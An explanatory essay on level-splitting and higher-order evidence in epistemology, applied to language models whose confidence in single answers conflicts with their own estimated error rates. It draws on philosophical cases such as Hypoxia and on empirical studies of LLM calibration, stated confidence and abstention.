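# Level-splitting and language models that are confident in answers they judge themselves unreliable about

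## The puzzle of confident belief combined with self-doubt

Level-splitting is a position in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. Its defenders hold that a person can rationally keep a belief at full strength while rationally judging that she is unreliable about such matters, or that her evidence does not support the belief. This is one side of a wider debate over how far signs of one's own fallibility should change one's mind. The debate took its present form in the 2000s, in work on how to respond when an equally well-informed person disagrees with you, but the worry is older. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, quotes Descartes, who rejected every proof he had once accepted because other people make mistakes in simple geometry and he thought himself just as prone to error.

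Philosophers built that debate around human reasoners. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a new kind of subject for it, because a user can ask a model a question and then ask how often it gets such questions wrong, and the two answers may be inconsistent.

Suppose a user asks a language model whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model answers with 95% confidence that they are not, and the pharmacology in its training material supports that answer. The user then asks how often the model is wrong on questions like this one. The model replies that about 40% of its answers about drug interactions are wrong, but it doesn't withdraw the warning or lower its confidence.

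The case is invented and the numbers are illustrative. The 95% is the model's *answer confidence*, its confidence in one particular answer. The 40% is its *domain error estimate*, its estimate of how often it is wrong on questions of a given kind. The two figures do not contradict each other on their face, because any one answer may be among the model's easy ones. The puzzle is whether 95% confidence is still reasonable when the model has no reason, apart from the reasoning that produced the answer, to think this answer more reliable than its usual answers to such questions.

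### Hypoxia and the basic terms

Philosophers usually discuss the human version of this question through a case called Hypoxia, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* adapts from Miriam Schoenfield. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps support one answer or the other to degree 0.99. She does the calculation and correctly concludes from the readings that she has enough. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to be at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the sufferer feeling clear-headed. Aisha knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get it right only 50% of the time.

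The gauges, dials and maps are Aisha's *first-order evidence*, meaning evidence that bears directly on the question she is trying to answer. The altitude reading is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well she has reasoned, how reliable she is, or what her evidence supports. It has no direct bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. In the drug case, the pharmacology is first-order evidence, and whatever the 40% estimate is based on is higher-order evidence.

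Aisha's case closely resembles the model's but differs in two ways. On a yes-or-no question, a 50% success rate is no better than a coin toss, so if Aisha heeds the warning, her calculation is worthless to her, whereas an answerer who is right 60% of the time still does better than guessing. Hypoxia is also temporary, and Aisha can end it by descending, while the model's error rate describes its ordinary performance.

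A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Aisha's credence that she has enough fuel is about 0.99 before she looks at the altimeter, and the model's 95% is a credence of 0.95, if it is a credence at all. *Outright belief* is all or nothing. Someone who believes outright that the tank holds enough fuel takes this as true in further reasoning and starts planning the landing. The distinction matters for the drug case because much of the philosophical argument concerns outright belief, while the model gives percentages. Whiting, who discusses only outright belief, warns that conclusions about it may not carry over neatly to credences.

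*Defeat* is the loss of justification for a belief because of new evidence. In an ordinary case, you see a wall that looks red, then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, and the wall's appearance stops being a good reason to think it is red. You need not think that you reasoned badly before you knew about the lamp. Aisha's situation is stranger, as Richard Feldman pointed out, because if she takes the hypoxia seriously, she has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion and whether she handled them properly.

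David Christensen also noted that, oddly, Aisha's altitude gives only her a reason to doubt that the fuel will last. A colleague on the ground who sees the same readings and knows about her altitude has no such reason. Similarly, a more accurate system given the same pharmacology as the drug model could draw the same conclusion and ignore the drug model's error rate.

If Aisha stays confident about the fuel while accepting that her calculation was probably worthless, she is in a state of *epistemic akrasia*, named after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, defines akrasia for outright belief as believing a claim while also believing that one is not justified in doing so on one's present evidence. Other writers describe the self-criticism as a judgment about what the evidence supports.

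On either wording, the drug model is not yet akratic. A 40% error rate makes it unreliable, but a belief can be justified even if its source is unreliable. A weather forecaster may read the data as well as anyone could and still be wrong often. The model becomes akratic if it also judges, from its record, that its confidence in this answer is unjustified, and stays confident anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as an open question whether higher-order evidence matters because it concerns our rationality or because it concerns our reliability.

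### Four responses

Level-splitters let Aisha's beliefs about the world follow her first-order evidence and her beliefs about her own rationality follow her higher-order evidence. After seeing the altimeter, she stays highly confident about the fuel but also believes her evidence probably does not support this confidence. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Brian Weatherson, Allen Coates, Timothy Williamson and Ralph Wedgwood have all defended versions of this position, with different arguments. A model that kept both its 95% and its 40% would at least fit the pattern they defend.

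Michael Titelbaum also thinks Aisha should keep her belief, but he thinks she should give up her doubt. On his *right-reason view*, anyone should respond this way to a misleading warning about sound reasoning. His slogan is that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". Clayton Littlejohn holds a related view, and Declan Smithies holds one for ideally rational thinkers. In the drug case, Titelbaum's view rules out thinking that this well-supported answer is unjustified. It is less clear that the view rules out the 40% figure, which may be an accurate count.

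*Calibrationism*, by contrast, holds that Aisha's credence in her conclusion should match her expected reliability, judged independently of the calculation in question, so it drops to 0.5. The drug model's credence would drop to 0.6, since no independent evidence singles this answer out. Adam Elga took this view of disagreement between peers, and Sliwa and Horowitz (2015), in *Respecting all the evidence*, propose a related principle meant to give proper weight to both kinds of evidence. Feldman agrees that the higher-order evidence defeats the belief, though he writes about what one may believe outright rather than about credences.

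Christensen and Alex Worsnip think that each side is partly right, because Aisha faces demands that she cannot meet all at once. Christensen thinks these demands all come from rationality and conflict with one another, while Worsnip thinks they come from two separate standards.

### Conflicting requirements and separate standards

Christensen (2021), in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, illustrates the conflict with a logical inference instead of a fuel gauge. Aisha's co-pilot, whom she rightly trusts, tells her that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or the twins Layla and Lola both were. Aisha concludes that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was. The inference is valid, because if Karla was born in May then Kayla wasn't, so both twins were. Aisha then realizes that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, and remembers that she has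 often made confident mistakes in that condition. Her co-pilot, an expert logician wearing an oxygen mask, also tells her that the conclusion does not follow.

If Aisha drops her confidence in the conclusion, she breaks a constraint that logic puts on credences. The laws of probability require someone with a credence of 0.99 in each of two premises to have a credence of at least 0.98 in what they jointly entail. If she keeps her confidence, she has to tell herself that the premises really do entail the conclusion, so hypoxia can't have impaired her reasoning this time, which looks absurd. Christensen concludes that both requirements are genuine and that Aisha will violate one whatever she does. He still thinks she should lose confidence, though doing so leaves what the moral philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse calls a "residue", something amiss even in the least bad choice.

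Whiting describes a standard worry about such dilemmas. If Aisha must do each of two things, it seems to follow that she must do both. If "must" implies "can", it then follows that she can do both, but she can't. Some philosophers reject one of these steps. Smithies objects on different grounds, arguing that there can be no value in satisfying requirements that nobody could jointly satisfy. Christensen replies that rationality comes in degrees, and that more of it is better even where perfection is impossible in principle, just as an efficient car is worth having although no car could be perfectly efficient.

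Worsnip, in *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited*, distinguishes two ways of assessing beliefs. *Substantive* rationality is responding correctly to one's evidence, and *structural* rationality is having attitudes that fit together. A person who denies human-caused climate change despite decisive expert testimony is substantively irrational, but her beliefs may still be coherent. Epistemic akrasia is a structural failing. To show that the two standards can conflict, Worsnip imagines a young detective, Mabel, whose clues don't point to any particular suspect. Her great-aunt Miss Marple, who is famously good at weighing evidence, mistakenly tells her that the clues support the vicar's guilt. Mabel's total evidence may now support both suspending judgment about the vicar's guilt and believing that her evidence supports his guilt. If she follows her evidence on both points, her attitudes will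 be incoherent.

In 2018 Worsnip thought nothing could settle which standard a person in this position ought to satisfy, but he now argues that coherence takes precedence. Part of his reason is that Mabel cannot know that her evidence is misleading her about what it supports, since it would stop misleading her once she knew. That gives her an excuse for failing to follow it. She has no such excuse for incoherence, because the demand to be coherent applies in every situation and she needs no special information to see that it applies in hers.

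In Aisha's case, this counts against the level-splitter's combination of belief and doubt, but coherence alone does not determine which of the two she should drop. The same uncertainty would be awkward in practice for the drug model, since dropping the belief would retract a correct warning about a dangerous drug combination, while dropping the doubt would mean discounting the model's own record.

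Christensen objected to Worsnip's earlier view, on which coherence alone counted as rationality. On that view, someone who believes that giant lizards run the world, and that the evidence supports this, could be perfectly rational. In his later paper, Worsnip treats coherence and fit with the evidence as equally genuine kinds of rationality, so he can say that the lizard theorist is substantively irrational. One might then wonder how much he still disagrees with Christensen, since on both views the agent is bound to violate some standard that well-functioning thinkers ordinarily meet. Whiting raises that question too, and he notes that level-splitters have moved in a similar direction, often granting that the akratic combination violates some further standard even though each belief in it is rational.

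Schoenfield draws a different distinction, between the plan that would be best if one followed it perfectly and the plan that is best to make. Someone who has to leave the house at 10:30 and always runs late should plan to leave at 10. Likewise, "believe what the gauges support" may be the best plan to follow, while "distrust your sums at high altitude" is the better plan to make for a thinker who expects to err. Knoks's *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic* develops an approach that gives up the assumption behind the dilemma, that requirements of rationality are strict, and treats them as ideals that can conflict.

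### When a model can count as believing

All of these positions concern believers, so they apply to the drug model only if it has states that count as beliefs and as judgments about itself. Two pieces of text from the same system are not enough to show that it does. Agolli points out that a model may assert something under one prompt and disown it under another merely because the prompts differ, and that an assertion need not express a belief, nor a stated confidence a judgment about one's own justification. The 40% figure could come from articles about how often chatbots get medicine wrong and have no connection to how this system handles drug questions.

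On Agolli's account, whether a model fits the description depends on the role each state plays. To believe that the two medicines are dangerous together, the model would have to use the claim as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and let it guide its actions. For instance, it would refuse to draw up a schedule that combines them and would look for a substitute. A working hypothesis has a more limited role, because one draws out its consequences only conditionally, to decide what to check next. The model's self-assessment would also have to govern how it qualifies its report, whether it seeks a second source, and how it responds when someone asks whether the interaction is established.

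Both states would also have to persist, each on its own grounds, so that one could change without the other. Otherwise the replies might express a single attitude inconsistently. Experimenters can investigate whether any existing model meets these conditions by altering its internal states and observing what changes.

If the drug model fails them, the mismatch between 95% and 40% remains, and anyone who relies on the warning still has to decide how to interpret it. But the mismatch is then between two processes inside a machine. Agolli concludes that in that case the epistemology of akrasia would apply only to how the processes relate, not to the model as a believer.

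## When confidence in each answer contradicts a high error rate

Suppose the drug model's figures are credences. Before asking whether it is rational to hold both, we can ask whether both are consistent with the laws of probability. The answer depends on what the 40% is about.

### Adding up credences

Imagine that a model has answered 100 questions about drug interactions and is 95% sure of each answer. (All the batches of answers in this section are hypothetical.) If a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, an answer with a credence of 0.95 has an expected score of 0.95. The number of correct answers is the sum of the 100 scores, and the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values. The model's credences therefore imply that the expected number of correct answers is 95. If the model also expects only 60 of the same answers to be correct, its credences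 are *incoherent*, meaning that they break the laws of probability.

Dependence between the answers affects how widely the number of correct answers can vary, but not the expected number. This holds even if many of the answers rest on the same mistake about, say, how the liver breaks drugs down. Suppose there are two answers, each held with 0.95 confidence. If they are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.9025 and the chance that exactly one is right is 0.095, so the expected number of correct answers is 1.9. If they are either both right or both wrong, there is a 0.95 chance of two correct answers and a 0.05 chance of none, which again gives 1.9.

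A model that is 95% sure of each of 100 answers can still take the possibility of a 40% error rate somewhat seriously, but 40% can't be its estimate. It expects five wrong answers, so its credence that 40 or more are wrong can be as high as 5/40, or 12.5%. Any higher credence would by itself push the expected number of errors above five.

High confidence and a high error rate contradict each other only when they concern the same answers. A 40% error rate for drug questions in general is compatible with 95% confidence in a batch of easy ones. Even within a single batch, a high error rate can be consistent with high confidence in some answers if the model is less confident in others. If its confidence is 95% in each of 50 answers and 25% in each of the other 50, those levels imply 47.5 + 12.5 = 60 correct answers out of 100, which matches a 40% error rate.

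There is less room for this when the questions are yes-or-no, as the drug question was. A model that is only 25% sure of "yes" is 75% sure of "no" and should answer "no", so its confidence in an answer it gives should never fall below 50%. A model that expects 60 correct answers out of 100 can therefore be 95% sure of at most 22 of them, even if it is guessing on the rest. It can give one confident warning and still hold the 40% estimate, but it can't consistently do both if it gives confident warnings routinely. Experimenters can look for this mismatch in real models by comparing average answer confidence with the domain error estimate on the same questions.

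Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish unreliable faculties, which don't track the truth very well, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to be wrong. A model that gets 40% of yes-or-no questions wrong is only unreliable. If it got 60% wrong, it would do better by reversing all its answers, and it is hard to see how it could believe this about its current answers and leave them unchanged. Egan and Elga prove limits on how far one can reasonably think oneself mistaken about a subject.

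### Which figure should change

Incoherence shows that something has to change, but it doesn't show whether the model should lower its confidence or revise its error estimate. Egan and Elga favor changing the answers. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen 2007) recounts their example of Professor X, a geologist who studies Professor Z's record and concludes that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. She then discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga think she should change her geological opinions, because her bad record is evidence that her present views are mistaken.

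The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* objects that this leaves her without a reason to change. If she can't coherently regard her present self as an anti-expert, she can apply the description only to her past self, and a fault in her past self is no reason to revise what she thinks now. This seems too quick, because a bad record can be evidence about a present answer, just as a thermometer's past errors are evidence about today's reading, and nobody has to be incoherent first to use that evidence. But the objection is right that coherence explains little here. Egan and Elga also discuss a teacher with a failing memory, who is 90% sure that a student's name is Sarah when he would once have been 99% sure. Their calculation shows how he should then respond to hearing someone call her Kate, but not why the news about his memory should have lowered his confidence from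 99% to 90%.

Coherence may even prevent a forecaster from correcting her confidence in light of her own record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cite a 1982 result by Dawid about forecasters who make a series of predictions. Such a forecaster would be incoherent if she revised her confidence because a finite record suggested that it didn't match her success rate, however strong the evidence. So the case for letting the 40% lower the 95% has to rest on something other than the addition rule, such as calibrationism.

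### Three things "I am unreliable here" can mean

Whether level-splitting can help the model depends on whether its self-doubt is a belief about the world or about its own rationality. "I am unreliable here" may mean that many of the model's answers on a topic are false, that its reasoning about the topic is often unsound, or that its evidence does not support the answer it gave.

If the model means that 40 of its 100 answers are false, it is claiming that in 40 cases the drugs do not behave as it described. That is a belief about the world, just as the answers are, so there are not two levels for level-splitting to separate. Level-splitters, like everyone else, cannot consistently be 95% sure of each answer and expect only 60 to be correct.

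Claiming that the evidence doesn't support an answer is different from claiming that the answer is false, because an unsupported answer may still be true. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, points out that overconfidence means being more confident than one should be, which is not the same as being wrong. Someone who is 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads isn't overconfident, even if it lands tails.

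Dorst also shows that doubt about one's own confidence can be coherent. In his example, an author is 0.7 confident of his paper's thesis but unsure whether his evidence warrants 0.7 or only 0.6. The model distributes his credence over four possibilities:

| | His evidence warrants 0.7 | His evidence warrants 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The thesis is true | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| The thesis is false | 0.15 | 0.15 |

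The four numbers add up to 1. The top row sums to his 0.7 credence in the thesis, and the right-hand column sums to his 0.25 credence that he is overconfident. His average estimate of what his credence in the thesis should be is 0.675, slightly below his actual credence. The laws of probability don't require him to close that gap, though one may think he ought to.

People seem to live with larger gaps of this kind. Most of us overrate our abilities, and Elga (2003) observes in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it* that we fail to correct for this bias even after learning about it. We knowingly keep beliefs that differ from the ones we think our evidence supports. He suggests we can ease the tension by wavering between two states, one that allows for the bias and one that doesn't. A model would be doing something similar if its confidence dropped whenever a user mentioned its record and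 then recovered.

A model can doubt its reasoning and still be confident in its answers, since unsound reasoning sometimes reaches the truth. Suppose the model thinks that 40% of its reasoning about drugs is unsound and that its sound reasoning always gives the right answer. It can still expect 95 correct answers out of 100, but only if it expects 35 of the 40 unsound cases to come out right. If it thinks its unsound reasoning does no better than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions, it can expect only 80 correct answers. Level-splitting may allow the model to combine high confidence with a low opinion of its reasoning, but the model then has to think that its unsound reasoning is right surprisingly often.

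It is easy to confuse how often people get the answer right with how often they correctly judge what their evidence supports. In *Respecting all the evidence*, an anesthesiologist called Anton correctly works out that his patient needs dose B rather than dose A. The hospital chef then tells him that he has eaten mushrooms that distort reasoning, and that doctors in his condition prescribe the right dose only 60% of the time. According to the level-splitting view, which Sliwa and Horowitz go on to criticize, Anton should stay highly confident that B is right but be only 0.6 confident that his evidence supports B. But the chef's 60% was how often doctors get the dose right.

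The difference matters because, in the story, a doctor who correctly evaluates medical evidence of this kind will find the right dose. If Anton is certain of this, he must have the same credence that B is the right dose as he has that his evidence supports B, so the level-splitting verdict would be incoherent. Defenders of that verdict have to allow that the evidence might support the wrong dose, or at least that Anton might reasonably think so.

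### Why a single confident answer must be an exception

Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia, has done only one calculation, so there is no batch of answers to add up. But she knows that her answer was "enough fuel", which is wrong exactly when there isn't enough fuel. By the rules of probability, her credence that she got it wrong must therefore equal her credence that there isn't enough. If she is 0.99 confident that the fuel will last, she must also be 0.99 confident that her calculation gave the correct answer. Yet she knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

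The pilot's confidence is consistent with the error rate, because half of the pilots in her situation get the right answer and she may be one of them. But she has to regard this occasion as an exception to the usual rate, and the drug model has to do the same if it is 95% sure of its warning.

Sliwa and Horowitz, following Roger White, treat reliability as a propensity rather than a track record, so a bad thermometer may happen to give a run of accurate readings. A single exception is unremarkable, but treating many cases as exceptions leads to the bootstrapping objection. If each of 100 independent answers has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least 95 are right is less than one in a trillion.

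Aisha could explain the exception by saying that hypoxia has not affected her reasoning, or that it may well have but she got the right answer anyway. Someone who holds the right-reason view can give the first explanation. The level-splitter wants Aisha to take seriously the possibility that her evidence doesn't support her answer, so her explanation has to rely more on luck.

Suppose Aisha has a credence of 0.99 that she has enough fuel, but thinks her readings are equally likely to strongly support "enough fuel" and "not enough". Her credence of 0.99 must then be the average of her credences given each possibility. Even if she is certain that she has enough fuel given that the readings support it, her credence must be at least 0.98 given that they support the opposite. So she has to think she would almost certainly be lucky enough to reach Hawaii even if her gauges and maps strongly indicated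 that she wouldn't.

The laws of probability allow this, because they don't require anyone to treat evidence as a guide to the truth. A level-splitter could add that Aisha still has the readings, and that they support "enough fuel" whatever she supposes about them. I think most people would still find her position very strange, whether or not anything is wrong with it.

The derivation assumes that Aisha knows what her answer was, but it doesn't require her to know her credences perfectly. That requirement would be a problem, because Christensen argues that even an ideally rational person shouldn't be certain of their own credences. He imagines psychologists telling him that, like most people in his culture, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. Supposing he does, he would still put the chance that he is the Messiah below one in a million. So he can reasonably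 regard a credence he may well have as far too high.

A language model may lack even the simpler kind of self-knowledge. If a user asks about its error rate in a new conversation without showing it the earlier answers, it may not know what it said. It could then be 95% sure of each claim about the drugs and still coherently expect that 40% of its answers were wrong, because it suspects that it often told users something else. Once it can see its answers, it can no longer reconcile the two estimates this way.

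### Outright belief and the preface paradox

The model may state all 100 answers flatly, without giving a percentage for each, and when asked, estimate that about 40% of them are probably wrong. If its answers express outright beliefs, its position resembles that of an author who has checked and believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that some of them are surely false. In this *preface paradox*, her beliefs cannot all be true, yet each of them seems reasonable.

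Her credences are not paradoxical. If the book makes 500 claims and she is 99% sure of each, she should expect five errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of no errors is below 1%.

The model is harder to excuse in the same way, because it expects 40% of its answers to be false, while the author expects only 1% of her claims to be. Suppose that believing something requires a credence of at least *t*. Then each believed answer has at most a 1 − *t* chance of being false, and by the addition rule the expected error rate among the believed answers is at most 1 − *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, the model can expect at most 10% of its believed answers to be false. To expect 40%, it needs a threshold of 0.6 or lower. Such a threshold is possible, since philosophers who accept one usually put it above 0.5. But the drug model was puzzling because it was 95% confident, and a belief that requires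 only 60% confidence is much weaker.

In *Epistemic Akrasia and Belief-Credence Dualism*, Jackson and Tan (2022) reject the idea that belief is just credence above a threshold. They describe Taylor, who believes that her friends and family think ill of her, even though she has a low credence that they do and knows she shouldn't believe it. Her only apparent evidence is that they have been speaking less lately, and she knows that her move abroad and demanding new job easily explain this.

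Jackson and Tan conclude from Taylor's case that belief and credence are distinct states, and that neither reduces to the other. If belief were credence above a threshold, Taylor wouldn't believe that her family think ill of her, because her credence is too low. Lowering the threshold until her credence counts as a belief doesn't help much. She regards her low credence as a reason to give up the belief, so a single state would be defeating itself. One could reply that Taylor just has two beliefs, that her family think ill of her and that this is unlikely. Jackson and Tan find this analysis less natural, but admit that their argument probably won't persuade someone already committed to it.

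If they are right, the 1 − *t* limit no longer applies to everything a thinker believes. A model could believe all 100 answers outright, have an average credence of 0.6 in them, and coherently expect 40 errors. Coherence would not make the beliefs rational, and Jackson and Tan present Taylor's akrasia as a lapse in rationality. The limit would still apply to the original drug model, because its 95% is a credence and has to obey the addition rule.

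Martin Smith is more permissive about a case that Jackson and Tan discuss. A witness who is 85% reliable says that the bus that hit a pedestrian belonged to the Blue Bus Company. You then learn that the company owned only 5% of the buses operating in the area that day, which lowers the probability that the witness is right to about 23%. Smith thinks you can rationally keep believing the witness while lowering your credence to that level. If that is right, a model might rationally keep believing a well-supported warning after its error record had lowered its credence in the warning, but it would have to stop reporting 95% confidence.

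## What has been measured in language models

Real language models sometimes give conflicting figures, as the drug model does. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave an average confidence of 87% in its answers to 100 hard factual questions, but estimated that it would get only 25% of them right. The two figures came from separate prompts, however, and when GPT-4o made its estimate after answering, the estimate was 78%. The significance of such figures for the puzzle depends on how experimenters obtain them and whether they bear on what the model does.

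### Confidence in a single answer

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and then choosing one. When a question has numbered options, the probability the model assigns to "2" as its answer can serve as its confidence in option 2. These raw probabilities are often too extreme, so experimenters *calibrate* them, which means adjusting them so that, for example, about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct. In a common method called temperature scaling, they divide the scores that the model converts into probabilities by a constant, which they choose using a separate set of questions. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used a constant of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B. On a question with two options, that turns a raw 99%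 into about 80%.

This makes it hard to say which figure is the model's credence. The 80% matches the model's record better, but it comes from a fit the experimenters made, and the model may still be using the 99%.

Calibration leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so it doesn't affect how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A standard measure of this separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored 0.90 on four-option factual questions, so its token probabilities carry a lot of information about which of its answers are right.

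*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes two ways to get a model to estimate how likely it is to be right. In the first, the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is true, called P(True). For the second, the researchers trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any particular answer. P(True) gave encouraging results across many kinds of task. The P(IK) predictions carried over only partly to new tasks, where they were less well calibrated. By the addition rule, the average of P(IK) over a batch of questions estimates the model's success rate on that batch, so a model with poorly calibrated P(IK) will also give a poor estimate of its error rate in a domain.

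In an ordinary conversation, a user sees only the model's stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares stated confidence with token probabilities on 2,487 medical exam questions. All the models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, with typical values from 90% for Llama 3.1 70B to 100% for GPT-3.5. Their token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% significantly more often when the answer was correct. If the drug model were like these, a user could learn almost nothing from its stated 95% about whether to trust the warning.

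A model's confidence ratings can also be incoherent regardless of its error rate. When a multiple-choice question has one correct option out of four, the model's confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports average totals of roughly 198% to 315% when the experimenters presented the answers as the model's own, and roughly 135% to 243% when they presented them as the user's. A model with a total of 200% is on average 50% sure of each option, even though only one can be right. The effect of this framing varied widely. On one benchmark, presenting answers as the model's own rather than the user's raised stated confidence by 30 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by less than one point for Qwen3 30B.

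Stated confidence may measure something other than how likely an answer is to be correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts, one in which the model reads its confidence off the token probabilities that produced its answer, and one in which it further evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gives evidence that stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. In four models, it predicted whether the model would later answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After a statistical adjustment, the remaining part of stated confidence was still related to the later choice but had almost no relation to correctness. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, showed the same pattern.

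If Kumaran is right, a stated 95% is closer to an outright belief than to a credence, and the addition rule may not apply to it. A model that stated 95% for every answer but predicted a 40% error rate would then commit to answers too readily, but it wouldn't necessarily be incoherent. Users would probably still read the 95% as a probability.

Experimenters can also avoid relying on the model's reports about itself by training a *classifier*, a simple program that predicts from the model's internal states whether its answer is correct. Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues (2025), who found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that such classifiers detected errors better than asking the model whether its answer was true. For one model on one dataset, the classifier scored 0.85 on the separation measure and the model's own assessment scored 0.74. The model therefore contained some information about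 its errors that its reports left out. However, the classifiers transferred poorly from one dataset to another, and a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tests two model families on trivia questions. It finds that asking a model the same question several times and counting how often its answers agree is a poor substitute for asking about its confidence, because a model often repeats the same mistake.

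### Expected accuracy on a whole set

Experimenters can get a domain error estimate by asking a model how many questions in a set it will get right, or how many it has got right. Xu and colleagues did both, usually with ten questions at a time. They told the model either to read the questions and estimate how many it could answer correctly, without answering them, or to answer them and then estimate its score. They also asked the model to state its confidence in each answer, which gives an average answer confidence for the same set of questions.

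The table shows the results for GPT-4o on two sets of 100 factual questions and for four other models on expert-level multiple-choice physics questions. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the range of actual scores across the three prompts.

| Model and questions | Average confidence in single answers | Expected score, asked after answering | Expected score, asked before answering | Actual score |
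|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hard factual questions | 87 | 78 | 25 | 31–36 |
| GPT-4o, easier factual questions | 77 | 78 | 75 | 74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, physics | 99 | 93 | 72 | 34–37 |
| Llama 3 8B, physics | 82 | 81 | 53 | 32–34 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, physics | 83 | 81 | 74 | 40–43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, physics | 88 | 89 | 71 | 33–36 |

On the hard questions, every model was more confident in its individual answers than its advance estimate of its accuracy justified. GPT-4o's low estimate didn't just reflect a general tendency to underestimate itself, since it predicted it would get 75% of the easier questions right and got 74%.

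One of the figures reported for the 25% estimate must be a misprint. Xu and colleagues give a calibration error of 6 points, but the expected score of 25% is 11 points below the actual score of 36%. Calibration error averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. Whichever one of the three figures is wrong, the estimate was far below 87%.

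None of these results yet shows a model holding both figures at once, as the drug model does. The addition rule applies to credences held at the same time, and a model may not foresee, before it answers, how sure it will be afterwards. A person can coherently expect to be stumped by a crossword clue and then feel certain of the word that comes to mind, although GPT-4o's new certainty was mostly misplaced.

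The conflict mostly disappears when the model is asked for its expected score after it has answered, which is a fairer test. GPT-4o's expected score and its confidence in its answers were then nine points apart, and the gap was within about six points for each of the four physics models. The gaps narrowed because the expected scores were higher, while confidence in the answers did not fall. This looks less like level-splitting than like a loss of self-doubt after answering.

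This is not conclusive, because Xu and colleagues report averages from separate prompts. A better test would have a model answer a batch of questions, state its confidence in each answer, and estimate its score, in one conversation. The experimenter could then point out any mismatch between the stated confidence and the estimated score, and see which the model revised. The models in the table also date from December 2023 to September 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

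People show a similar gap. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting reported in 1991 that people are more confident in their individual answers than in their overall score. That doesn't show that the gap has the same cause in people and models. Xu and colleagues compare their models with human data from Moore and Healy (2008), in which people overestimated their scores on hard tests and underestimated them on easy ones. The models did this too, but their confidence changed less with question difficulty than people's did.

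It is also unclear how much a model's expected score reflects a judgment about itself. Xu and colleagues told models to answer as a person of a particular race, gender and age. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet predicted lower scores when answering as women than as men, although their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's predictions varied much less. Predictions that change with an assigned identity must come at least partly from stereotypes about people.

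Studies often find that language models are overconfident. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) studied the accuracy of models' confidence judgments in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. They detected overconfidence in successive versions of several chatbots over two years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict their success on single tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would succeed at.

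Barkan and colleagues also found that some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions after failing at tasks earlier in the same context, while others did not. This doesn't show that the unresponsive models were level-splitting, since they may not have judged their record to be bad.

### How confidence affects abstention

A model's confidence figure is more plausibly a credence if it guides what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether it does by letting models abstain. GPT-4o first had to answer 1,000 four-option questions and got 63.7% right. It then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

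GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second far better than the difficulty of the question did. At a calibrated confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer. Ten more points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain.

To find out whether confidence causes these choices, the experimenters altered the internal states of a second model, Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which its confidence in its best answer was well above its confidence in abstaining, and 25 on which the margin was small. They computed the average difference between its internal states on the two sets, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of these questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised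 it as far as possible. Accuracy on the questions it answered differed much less, at 59.2% and 53.7% respectively.

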